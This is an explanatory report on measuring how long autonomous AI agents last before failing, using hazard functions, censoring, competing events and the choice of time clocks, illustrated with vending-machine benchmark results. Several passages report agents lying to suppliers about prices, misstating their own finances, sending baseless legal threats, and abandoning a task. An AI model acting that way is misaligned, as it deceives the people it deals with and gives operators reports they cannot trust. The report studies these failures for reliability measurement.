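# Survival analysis and time-to-failure measures for long-running AI agents

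## Agents, runs and the mathematics of survival

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. Medical researchers use it to study deaths and relapses, engineers to study machine failures, and economists to study how long people stay unemployed. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are systems built around a language model that work on their own for hours, days or weeks and may break down.

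Interest in the subject has grown as agents' tasks have become longer. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor had built a web browser with a swarm of agents powered by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It listed the cost of running such swarms for days or weeks among the obstacles to business use. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a November 2026 article on the website of the software engineer Martin Fowler, covers agents whose tasks take days or weeks. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, covers agents that have no planned end and act across many sessions.

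### The agent and its context window

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A language model alone takes in text and produces text. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in a program called the harness, which sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, such as a file reader or a web search. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for example to read a certain file. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. The loop continues until the model replies without a tool call or something else stops it. A run is one continuous attempt at a task, from start to failure, completion or cut-off.

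The text grows with every turn of the loop, and the model can take in only a limited amount at once. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In an example from *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a research agent has to compare eight review documents on the biology of ageing. Each is about 41,000 tokens long, so reading them all adds about 329,000 tokens before the agent has written anything. If a request is too long for the window, the model's servers reject it, and in He's code the session ends there. Models also recall the window's contents less accurately as it fills, an effect that developers call context rot and that can start well before the limit is reached.

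Developers therefore remove text as a run proceeds, and He compares the main ways of doing so. Compaction replaces the whole conversation with a summary, and the agent continues from that. Anthropic's service does this at 150,000 tokens by default. Tool-result clearing deletes only old results, such as the contents of a file, and keeps the record that the agent asked for them so that it can fetch them again. In a third method, the agent writes notes to a file outside the context window and reads them back after a compaction or at the start of a new session. Anthropic describes an agent playing the video game Pokémon that kept tallies and maps this way over thousands of steps and used the notes to resume its plans each time it lost its context.

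A summary may leave out a detail that turns out to matter later, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that irreversible choices about what to keep can cause failures. The system in that article stores a full log of events outside the context window, and a new harness can resume from this log if the old one crashes. A run can thus outlast both the program that started it and the text that the model first saw. An agent in its third week may have a context window that is an hour old, and it is not obvious whether to count such an agent as old or new when predicting its next failure.

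### What a success rate leaves out

Evaluations of agents usually report a success rate, the share of runs that reach their goal. Suppose an operator starts 100 runs with each of two agents, and 50 of each agent's runs complete 30 days of work. Both agents have a success rate of 50%, but all of the first agent's failures came in the first two days, and all of the second's came in the last week. The operator should watch the first agent closely at the start and can monitor it less after that. The second agent needs close attention in the last week, after three weeks without a failure.

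A success rate also depends on the length of the run. An agent that survives ten days half the time may be as reliable as one that survives thirty days one time in eight, as the example below shows. And a plain success rate does not properly account for runs that were still going when observation ended, which are common when the work lasts for weeks.

### Survival, hazard and median life

Survival analysis keeps the times. Let T be the time at which a run fails, counted from its start. The survival function is the probability that the run has not failed by time t:

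S(t) = P(T > t)

It starts at 1 and can only fall or stay level. The hazard is the rate of failure at time t among the runs that have lasted until t. Formally, one takes the probability of failure in a short interval of length Δ after t, given survival to t, divides it by Δ, and lets Δ shrink to zero:

h(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ

The condition "given survival to t" restricts the hazard to runs that are still going at t. Suppose 1,000 runs begin, 100 are still going at the start of day 21, and 20 of those fail that day. Only 2% of all runs failed on day 21, but a run that reached that day had a 20% risk of failing during it. The hazard reflects the 20% risk. It is a rate per unit of time, not a probability, so it can exceed 1. For example, a constant hazard of 3 per day means an average life of eight hours.

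Adding up the hazard from 0 to t (in calculus, integrating it) gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and the survival function follows from it:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

The hazard is the rate at which S(t) falls divided by S(t), which is the slope of −ln S(t). Since S(0) = 1, integrating the hazard from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t) = −ln S(t). Any one of the three functions therefore determines the other two. The median life is the time when S(t) reaches one half, or equivalently when H(t) reaches ln 2, about 0.693.

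Agents act in separate steps, and for them a version in steps is often more natural. Here the hazard of step j, written h(j), really is a probability: the chance of failing at that step after surviving all the earlier ones. To survive n steps a run must survive each in turn, so

S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

The statistical notebook *Survival modeling* illustrates this with five periods whose hazards are 5%, 8%, 12%, 15% and 20%. Multiplying the five values of 1 − h gives a survival probability of 0.523. Adding the hazards and putting the sum, 0.60, into the continuous formula gives exp(−0.60) = 0.549, which is slightly too high. The two results nearly agree when the hazard per step is small, because the exact contribution of each step to the sum is −ln(1 − h), which is close to h when h is small.

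A small risk of failure at each step adds up over a long run. An agent with a 0.1% chance of failing at each step gets through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time, and half of its runs fail within the first 693 steps.

### Three curves

Extrapolating beyond the observed runs requires an assumption about how the hazard changes with time. Three families of curves recur in work on agents.

| Curve | Survival S(t) | Hazard h(t) | Median life | Course of the hazard |
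|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−λt) | λ | ln 2 / λ | Constant |
| Weibull | exp(−λt^k) | kλt^(k−1) | (ln 2 / λ)^(1/k) | Falls if k < 1, constant if k = 1, rises if k > 1 |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/m)^β) | (β/m)(t/m)^(β−1) / (1 + (t/m)^β) | m | Falls throughout if β ≤ 1; rises and then falls if β > 1 |

The exponential curve has a single parameter, the rate λ. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the US standards agency's reliability handbook, notes that no other distribution has a constant failure rate. It adds that engineers can approximate any hazard curve by a series of constant rates, one for each week or month, so the exponential is useful even where the hazard changes slowly. If several independent causes can each end a run, the total hazard is the sum of their individual hazards, as Random Services' *The Exponential Distribution* proves for the exponential case. An agent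 that faces one kind of failure with a half-life of 30 days and another with a half-life of 15 days has an overall half-life of 10 days.

The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter k. The formulas above follow the form used in teaching notes from the University of Essex. (This report uses κ instead when researchers fit one such curve across many tasks.) The cumulative hazard is λt^k, so doubling the time multiplies it by 2^k. With k = 2, that factor is four, and the hazard rises in proportion to the age of the run. With k = 0.5, the factor is only about 1.4. The hazard then starts very high and keeps falling but never reaches zero, and every run eventually fails. A Weibull hazard cannot switch between rising and falling during a run.

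The hazard of a log-logistic curve can rise and then fall. Rocke (2024), in *Homework Assignment 1*, a problem set for a survival course, introduces the curve as the distribution in which the logarithm of the failure time follows a logistic curve. R Documentation's *Llogis* gives the hazard in the form shown in the table. The odds that a run has failed by time t are (t/m)^β, which is a straight line with slope β on logarithmic axes. If β is 1 or less, the hazard falls from the start. If β is above 1, the hazard starts at zero, peaks at t = m(β − 1)^(1/β), and then falls roughly as β/t. When β = 2, the peak is at the median life, m.

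A curve with a hump like this would fit an agent that is unlikely to fail early in its task, most likely to fail in the middle, and fairly dependable if it gets past that point. We would need data to know whether real agents behave this way.

### A half-life of ten days

An agent with a constant hazard and a median life of 10 days has a failure rate of λ = 0.693/10 = 0.0693 per day. A run that is working at the start of a day has a 1 − exp(−0.0693) = 6.7% chance of failing that day. This is slightly below 6.93% because fewer runs are left to fail as the day goes on. Half the runs are still going after 10 days, a quarter after 20 and an eighth after 30.

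Now consider a run that is already 20 days old. Its chance of lasting 30 days more is the share of runs that reach day 50 divided by the share that reach day 20:

S(50) / S(20) = 0.03125 / 0.25 = 0.125

This is the same 12.5% chance that a new run has, so having survived twenty days makes a run neither more nor less likely to fail. The same holds for every age and every further stretch of time, a property statisticians call memorylessness. Ten days is therefore a half-life in the same sense as for radioactive atoms, because half of the runs surviving at any age fail within the next ten days.

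Only the exponential curve has this property. Random Services gives the proof, which starts from the requirement that S(t + s) = S(t) × S(s) for all t and s. If a is S(1), then S(n) = a^n, because surviving n days means surviving one day n times in a row. Similarly, surviving one day means surviving an nth of a day n times, so S(1/n) is the nth root of a. Together these give S(t) = a^t for every fraction t, and because a survival function is continuous from the right, the formula holds for all other values of t too. This is the exponential curve with λ = −ln a.

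The next table gives all three families a median life of 10 days.

| Curve | Survives 1 day | Survives 20 days | Survives 30 days | 20-day-old run lasts 10 more days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 93.3% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Weibull, k = 0.5 | 80.3% | 37.5% | 30.1% | 80.2% |
| Weibull, k = 2 | 99.3% | 6.3% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 90.9% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Log-logistic, β = 2 | 99.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |

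A 20-day-old run is far safer than a new one under the first Weibull curve, so the operator would be wrong to replace it. Under the second curve, the run is nearly certain to fail before day 30.

The 50% in the last row matches the exponential figure only by coincidence, and a match at one age is not evidence of a constant hazard. On the same curve, a 10-day-old run has a 40% chance of lasting ten more days, and a 30-day-old run has a 59% chance.

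Toby Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) started much of the discussion of agents by proposing that their hazard is roughly constant, though Ord has since accepted that it probably falls. Anyone who plans to leave an agent running for weeks needs to know which of these shapes describes agents. A count of failures at day 10 can't distinguish the five curves, because they all pass through 50% there. The times of the failures are more informative, since the share of runs lost on the first day ranges from under 1% to almost 20% across the curves.

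## What counts as a failure in an ongoing role

Before drawing a survival curve, the analyst has to decide which event counts as failure. This is usually easy for a bounded task. A coding agent asked to fix a bug, for example, has failed if the tests still fail when it stops. An agent that runs a shop has no set endpoint, and it can do badly for months without any event that everyone would call the end. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such work as sustained operation, in which time passes and costs accrue whether or not the agent acts, and performance is an accumulated result rather than the completion of a goal.

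### Five candidate events

A hypothetical agent runs a vending machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. On day 6 it breaks its operator's rules by lying to a supplier about prices. It makes its last sale on day 40, with $400 in the bank, and from then on it only waits for the next day. The operator checks the accounts on day 60 and takes over.

| Event | Rule | Day of failure |
|---|---|---|
| First broken instruction | Any breach of a written rule | 6 |
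| Stopping work | The last sale | 40 |
| Output below a floor | Seven days in a row without a sale | 47 |
| Human intervention | The operator takes over | 60 |
| Ruin | Ten days in a row of unpaid fees | 250, if nobody had taken over |

A hundred such runs would give five different survival curves, some of which differ only by a delay. For example, if agents never resume after stopping, the seven-day floor moves the whole stopping curve seven days to the right.

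Counting bankruptcy as the failure can also change the curve's shape. Suppose agents stop work at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten days, and each then has enough cash for fifty more days of fees. Under the ten-day rule, no run goes bankrupt before day 60, and after that half of the remaining runs go bankrupt every ten days. An analyst who recorded only bankruptcies would find a hazard that starts at zero and then jumps, and a Weibull fit would give a shape parameter above 1. Agents would appear to wear out with age, although their risk of stopping work was constant.

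Anthropic has argued that the economic usefulness of models is limited by how long they can work without human intervention. But when someone intervenes depends on the supervisor as well as the agent. An operator who checks every morning will step in sooner than one who checks once a month, so the same agent can have different survival curves under the two operators.

### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the agent-testing company Andon Labs, has agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It looks up wholesalers, orders goods by email and sends a sub-agent, which stands in for a human helper, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and sales depend on price, weekday, season and weather. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent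 cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Their main score was final net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. They also recorded how many days passed before sales stopped.

| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Days until sales stop | Share of the run until sales stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82% |
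| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 13% |

The human's figure of 67 days is a minimum, because the human was still selling when the run ended. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. It therefore doesn't show that the human did worse than GPT-4o mini, whose figure was 71 days. Averages over five runs can also mislead. Gemini 1.5 Flash sold for 15 days on average, but four of its five runs failed within a few days without making a sale.

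Most breakdowns began with the same small mistake. A confirmation email gave the expected delivery date, and the agent sent the sub-agent to stock the machine on the morning of that date. If the goods had not arrived yet, the sub-agent reported an error, and the agent only had to wait. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which covered about 18 simulated days, the agent instead looked for a support team that did not exist and wrote to imaginary executives. It had also misread the rules and expected the run to fail after ten days without sales. At message 245 it announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fees continued, it reported them to the FBI as a cybercrime. It replied to automatic reminders to carry on by saying that the business was dead. By its own count, it had lost $24 in fees and still had $476.

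Under the ten-day rule, that business had not failed, because it had enough money for another 238 days of fees. If failure means stopping work, the run failed at message 245, and more than three quarters of its 1,076 messages came afterwards. The date of the last sale can't serve as the time of failure, because the agent never managed to stock the machine.

Other definitions of failure also misjudge some runs. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent wrote out its tool calls as ordinary sentences for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. Simulated time advances only when an agent uses a tool, so no more fees fell due and the run could not go bankrupt. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent sent daily threats of legal action to a supplier that had already delivered, and a rule based on activity would have counted it as working. An agent's own account can also be wrong. One Gemini 1.5 Pro agent reported being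 down to its last few dollars when it had about half its starting money. An agent that has stopped selling may also start again, as one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did.

Bankruptcy dates depend heavily on the cash reserve and the daily fee. An agent that does nothing lasts 260 days on $500. When Backlund and Petersson raised the fee to $5, every run of GPT-4o mini ended before day 100. With no fee, an idle agent can never go bankrupt. The definition of bankruptcy also varies. For Project Vend, in which a model ran a real shop, Anthropic defined it as a balance below $0. Under that rule, the idle agent would last 251 days.

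An agent can go bankrupt without being poor, because net worth includes stock. It may be unable to pay a $2 fee while it owns hundreds of dollars' worth of drinks. Backlund and Petersson write that every model had runs that went bankrupt, yet no model's lowest net worth was under $157.

### Current models

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best current ones do not break down in this way. In the successor test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat the agent or go out of business. A run ends early only if the agent misses payments for more than ten days in a row. The top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of decline.

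Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 later came twelfth. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agent suspected throughout the year that it was being tested. It also missed out on wholesale prices because it placed only small orders.

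Bankruptcy is therefore a poor way to tell the leading models apart, but some runs would still fail under a stricter definition. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas. It had just paid $1.35, and its current supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. If the operator had forbidden deception, that run would count as a failure by day 6, regardless of its later earnings. Andon Labs also quotes a lie by Opus 5.5 on day 200 of a run and one by Grok 4.7 on day 303. The quoted lies may not be the first in their runs, so these dates are only upper limits for the first breach.

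A floor on output can be stricter still. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* summary cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. If the floor were half that amount, every model would fail. The floor can also be the performance of a simple program. In AutoVend, where one agent manages 20 machines for 180 simulated days, Shi and colleagues compared five agents with a fixed set of inventory rules, and four of the agents did worse.

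The same problem arises with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test from December 2026 in which three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page, the largest loss was $503, so none went bankrupt, but ten made no sales. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing, yet it ranked first because it lost only $89 per business on average. Under a floor of one sale, all five of its businesses would count as failures. That may be too harsh after 77 hours, and a floor for a new business should normally apply only after a start-up period.

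### When an error enters and when it shows

Some failures begin well before anyone could notice them. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks, of which 1,184 failed. For each failed run, two people checked a language model's draft notes and marked three steps: the error that led to the failure (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (around step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (around step 16). The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

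In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

The choice between these dates matters, and so does the choice between any error and the decisive one. Agents made and corrected at least one error in 71% of the successful runs, so an analyst who counted the first error as the failure would record most successes as failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites the study by Zhao and colleagues as showing that the first error comes early, but that study dated the decisive error, which may not be the first.

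A decisive error is also hard to identify until the run is over. Zhao and colleagues had a language model read unfinished runs and judge whether they were already unrecoverable. It identified at most 29% of the unrecoverable runs and rarely flagged a failure in advance.

Wang and colleagues found a similar delay in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the larger of their two collections, errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure showed was 67% of the run. A language model dated the errors, and no human checked its notes. When they compared its dates with existing human labels for 88 runs, the two matched exactly in 40. The model's date was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. The human labels marked something slightly different, the step whose correction would have saved the run, but the comparison shows how much the date of onset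 depends on how onset is defined.

Neither study shows that the hazard falls with time. Both report when errors occurred in failed runs, but calculating the hazard also requires the number of runs still free of errors at each step, including those that later succeeded.

In long deployments, the date a failure is detected often depends on the inspection schedule. Suppose an operator inspects an agent every seven days and finds it working on day 7 but broken on day 14. Statisticians call this failure interval-censored because it happened at an unknown time between the two inspections. Its probability is S(7) − S(14), where S is the survival function, and a correct analysis uses that difference instead of assuming an exact failure date.

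Using the inspection date instead can distort the curve badly. With a constant hazard and a half-life of ten days, 62% of runs are still working on day 7 and 38% on day 14. If the operator dates every failure to the inspection that found it, the median life appears to be 14 days and the first six days appear free of risk. An inspection that finds no failure rules out only the failures it could have revealed. An inspector who looked for error messages at step 14 of the website run would have found none, although the decisive error had occurred twelve steps earlier.

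### Competing events

A run may end because the agent goes bankrupt, it quits or its budget runs out. Statisticians call these competing events because once one of them ends the run, the others can no longer happen in it. Even in an analysis of bankruptcy alone, a run in which the agent quit differs from a censored run, where observation stopped while the agent could still have gone bankrupt.

Take the earlier example of an agent with two kinds of failure, and let bankruptcy be the one with a half-life of 30 days and quitting the one with 15. The overall half-life is ten days, so 12.5% of runs are still going on day 30. The share of all runs that have gone bankrupt by time t is

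F_b(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h_b(u) S(u) du

where h_b is the hazard of bankruptcy and S is the probability of having avoided both events. A third of the total hazard comes from bankruptcy, so by day 30 bankruptcy has ended a third of the 87.5% of runs that are over, or 29%. Quitting has ended the other 58%.

If the analyst treats quitting as censoring, the estimated risk of bankruptcy by day 30 is 50%. Treating bankruptcy as censoring gives a 75% risk of quitting by the same day. These add up to 125%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. The 50% instead estimates how many runs would go bankrupt if no agent ever quit.

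Even that answer holds only if the agents that quit had the same prospects as those that carried on, which is unlikely in a vending business. An agent that closes its shop earns nothing, and if the fees continue, it will run out of money. Treating the run as censored removes from the data a run that was heading for bankruptcy.

Running out of budget is closer to ordinary censoring, because the experimenter sets the limit. But Vending-Bench limits messages, so an agent that sends more messages per day reaches the limit after fewer simulated days. If those agents are also less likely to fail, the limit ends the lowest-risk runs first. For a customer with a fixed budget, running out before the work is done is also a failure.

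Software crashes also need to be classified carefully. In 26 of one set of 58 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that a model provider's content filter had blocked a request and ended the agents' work. In 25 of these, the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had written. For a study of the agents' reasoning, this is a competing event, but the customer has still received a wrong or useless answer. Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that had timed out or crashed, including 1,197 of the 5,040 they had planned. Excluding a run is worse than censoring it, because the steps it survived are also lost from the count.

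### Writing the definition down

A failure event is usable only if someone can observe it. Loss of coherence, for example, has to be defined by something in a log, such as a week without a sale. Andon Labs applies a similar test to lies. It counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the agent's context window at the time, or if the agent's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

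The event also needs a date, or at least the dates of the inspections before and after it. The analyst should fix the rule before looking at the results. In the test with real businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on losses and last on sales, so an analyst who chose the measure afterwards could have chosen the winner. The event should also reflect a loss that someone cares about. Ten unpaid fees matter to the owner of the site, but the owner of the business was losing income long before that.

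An operator who cares about income could count a run of the vending machine as failed on the seventh day in a row without a sale, counting from day 15, and take the date from the sales log. Bankruptcy, a takeover by the operator and a software crash would be competing events, each with its own date. A run still making sales when its budget ends would be censored on that day. An operator who cares more about deception would need a different failure event and would have to read the agent's emails regularly to date it.

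## Which clock to use: steps, tokens, simulated days or real time

After defining the failure event, the analyst has to choose a clock to time it on. An agent's run has several clocks, which can advance at very different rates. Vending-Bench limits each run to 2,000 messages. Backlund and Petersson report that most runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours of real time, while weeks or months passed in the simulation. One model, o3-mini, reached day 222. If it had worked at an even pace and failed halfway, its failure time would have been 1,000 messages, 111 simulated days or a few hours of real time.

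### What each clock counts

| Clock | What it counts | When it stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Tool calls, model replies or messages | While the agent waits |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | While the agent waits |
| Simulated days | The date inside a simulated business | In Vending-Bench, while the agent calls no tools |
| Real time | Hours or days since the run began | Never |
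| Human time | Hours a skilled person would need for the task | It is a fixed number for each task |

A hazard "per step" means little unless the analyst defines a step, because researchers count actions in different ways. In *E-Commerce Bench*, where an agent runs online stores for a simulated year, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) define a turn as one reply from the model, which can contain a dozen tool calls. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3,668 tool calls in 1,367 turns, or 2.7 per turn, while Kimi K2.6 made 1,087 calls in 1,017 turns, or about 1.1 per turn.

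Token counts can also include or exclude repeated text. Vending-Bench's harness sends the model up to 30,000 tokens of history with every request, so most of the 25 million tokens are text the model has already read. An analyst would count all of them to estimate cost, but would count each token only the first time it appears to measure how much new material the agent has handled.

### Human time and METR's horizon

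The best-known measure of how long agents' tasks can be is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and METR doesn't publish their exact times because these depend on the provider and the setup. In a note on the measure's limits, one of its main authors at METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

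An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. A support agent that answers unrelated questions for a month does this kind of work. Its horizon may predict how well it handles a hard question, but it doesn't predict when the agent will break down.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long, in real time, the coding agent Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, was nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures the difficulty of tasks by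 how long they take humans, while Anthropic's measures real time in daily use, where people interrupt the agent. Real time also depends on how fast the model is and whether the agent divides the work among sub-agents. With five sub-agents working at once, a run can accumulate five times as many actions per hour.

Another drawback of human time for survival analysis is that METR assigns a time only to each task as a whole. If an agent fails partway through, an analyst would have to estimate how much of the human's work it had done by then.

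### Changing from one clock to another

Let g(t) be the number of actions an agent has taken by day t, and treat it as a smooth, rising curve. A run that is still going on day t is also still going at action g(t). Its survival function in days is therefore the survival function in actions, read at g(t), and the same is true of the cumulative hazard:

H_days(t) = H_actions(g(t))

The hazard is the slope of the cumulative hazard, so the chain rule of calculus gives

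h_days(t) = h_actions(g(t)) × g′(t)

The risk per day is the risk per action multiplied by g′(t), the number of actions per day. Duchesne's *Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis* (1999) gives the same formula for any measure of use, such as a car's mileage or an aircraft's landings.

An agent with a constant 0.1% risk of failure per action has a daily risk of 1 − 0.999^40 = 3.9% when it takes 40 actions a day, and 1 − 0.999^10 = 1.0% when it takes 10. If its work drops from 40 actions a day to 10, an operator who plots failures by day will see the hazard fall by about three quarters, although the agent has not become more reliable.

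This affects forecasts. Suppose the workload drops after day 10. An agent that reaches day 30 will have taken 600 actions, and its chance of getting that far is 55%. An operator who extrapolated from the first ten days would expect 1,200 actions and a 30% chance.

A gradual slowdown can produce an exact Weibull curve. If the total number of actions grows with the square root of time, so that an agent needs four days to do twice the work of its first day, then a constant risk per action gives a Weibull curve in days with k = 0.5. An analyst would correctly report that the hazard per day falls, but this would not show that older runs handle each action better.

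Duchesne also proves that some clock always makes the hazard constant. If time is measured by the cumulative hazard, H(t), failure times follow an exponential distribution with a rate of 1. A constant hazard therefore depends on the clock as well as the agent, and an analyst can always get one by choosing the right clock.

Duchesne proposes a more demanding test. On what he calls an ideal time scale, the chance of survival depends only on the clock's reading, whatever pattern of use led to it. For agents, the test is to compare busy runs with quiet ones. If the risk of failure is 0.1% per action, runs with 40 actions a day have a half-life of 17 days, and runs with 10 a day have a half-life of 69 days. Both have a half-life of 693 actions, so their survival curves coincide when plotted by action. If curves plotted this way differ, the number of actions does not fully explain the risk.

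### How far the clocks diverge in tests

The two business simulations show how much the rate of work varies between models. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged roughly 60 messages per simulated day in its shortest run, while o3-mini averaged at most about nine in reaching day 222 within 2,000 messages. Backlund and Petersson also found that the average time a model took to fill its 30,000-token memory ranged from 9 simulated days for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 111 for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

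In E-Commerce Bench, every model that avoids bankruptcy covers the same 365 days. The harness gives each model a 128,000-token context window and drops the oldest text as it fills. The table uses three models from Fan and colleagues, none of which went bankrupt, and adds two invented risks to show the effect of the choice of clock.

| Model | Turns in the year | Windows of text discarded | Survives the year at 0.1% risk per turn | Survives the year at 10% risk per discarded window |
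|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 432 | About 3.5 | 65% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,017 | About 3.5 | 36% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2,628 | Nearly 19 | 7% | 14% |

Kimi K2.6 took more than twice as many turns as Opus 4.7 but discarded about the same amount of text, because each turn added 431 tokens instead of 1,058. Kimi would be much more likely than Opus to fail during the year if failures depended on the number of turns, but about as likely if they depended on the amount of text. GPT-5.5 added 2,759 tokens per turn and discarded 28 windows in half as many turns as Gemini. It would discard even more over a full year, because two of its five runs went bankrupt on day 17 and are included in the averages.

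The rate of work can also change during a run. In Vending-Bench, the average number of tool calls per day dropped markedly for all models after about day 120, but Backlund and Petersson attribute most of the decline for o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to runs that had already ended. Suppose five runs each make 20 calls a day and three of them end. The average over all five runs drops from 20 to 8, which resembles the slowdown in the worked example, although the two remaining runs still make 20 calls a day. To convert a hazard per action into a hazard per day, the analyst needs the rate of work among runs that are still going.

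### Idle time

Some of the slowdown was real. In its most profitable run, o3-mini sometimes only waited for the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers. Across its runs, long stretches with few tool calls coincided with a fall in net worth around day 150.

Whether to count idle time depends on the reason for it. An agent that answers customers' emails may have nothing to do at night, and it can't send a wrong reply while it waits. Including those hours makes its hourly failure rate look lower than it is when the agent is working, while measuring time in actions excludes them.

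Measuring time in actions is misleading when an agent fails by going too long without a result. Suppose an agent fails on its seventh day in a row without a sale. An agent that only skips to the next day reaches that limit seven actions after its last day with a sale, while one that takes 20 actions a day and still sells nothing reaches it after 140. Measured in actions, the first agent seems to fail much sooner, though both went a week without income.

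Duchesne's analysis assumes that use is external, meaning that the coming failure does not influence it, as with a car's mileage. Agents often violate this assumption because an agent may slow down before it fails. An analyst who sees a low risk per day among slow runs therefore cannot assume that slowing a healthy agent would protect it.

### Risks that follow the calendar

Some causes of failure don't depend on how much the agent does. A vendor may have an outage or replace the model behind the agent, and a website may change its layout. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of outages at AI services, records 709 disruptions lasting one to 24 hours at 17 model vendors from January 2025 to October 2026, an average of about two a month per vendor.

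A language model outage harms only systems that need the model at that moment. Wu found that on the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of addresses releasing new automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain fell to about two thirds of its normal level. Programs already running kept trading because they do not need a language model for each trade. An agent needs its model for every action, so an outage stops it unless it is idle. The run can still continue afterwards if the harness can wait and retry.

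Websites change whether or not an agent visits them. *An Illusion of Progress?*, a 2025 assessment of web agents, reports that 47% of the older test tasks it examined were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions of each of three websites, based on different eras of web design, and kept the tasks the same. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to the changes, and those that read the page's text became brittle after training on a single version. The results show that a change of layout alone can make an agent fail, but they can't be converted into a risk per week because the versions span decades of design.

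Use and calendar risks add up. Take an agent with a hazard of 0.001 per action and a further 0.01 per day from outside causes:

| Actions per day | Total hazard per day | Total hazard per action |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.00125 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.00200 |

When this agent's work drops from 40 actions a day to 10, its hazard per day falls by 60%, from 0.05 to 0.02, while its hazard per action rises by 60%. The hazard changes on both clocks even though the two underlying risks, one per action and one per day, are constant. Comparing the two workloads separates these risks. The 30 extra actions add 0.03 to the daily hazard, or 0.001 each, which leaves 0.01 per day that doesn't depend on the number of actions.

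Calendar risks depend on the date, not on the age of the run. An outage on 1 March hits a three-day-old run and a month-old run alike. If every run in a test starts on the same day, an outage on the tenth day will look like a risk that comes with running for ten days. Staggered starts avoid this. If one outage ends 50 runs, the analyst has observed one outage and should not treat the 50 failures as independent evidence.

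### Choosing a clock

Engineers faced the same choice with ordinary software. According to *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002), they modelled its failures only in calendar time until 1975, and the best model varied from project to project. John Musa of Bell Labs then proposed execution time, the time a processor spends running the program. This removed the effect of varying use, which made the models simpler and their predictions better. A sample project in Musa's *Software Reliability Modeling* has 136 failures in about 25 hours of execution, spread over 96 calendar days. Musa's method estimates the risk in execution time, then uses a separate model of the testing work to convert the results into dates.

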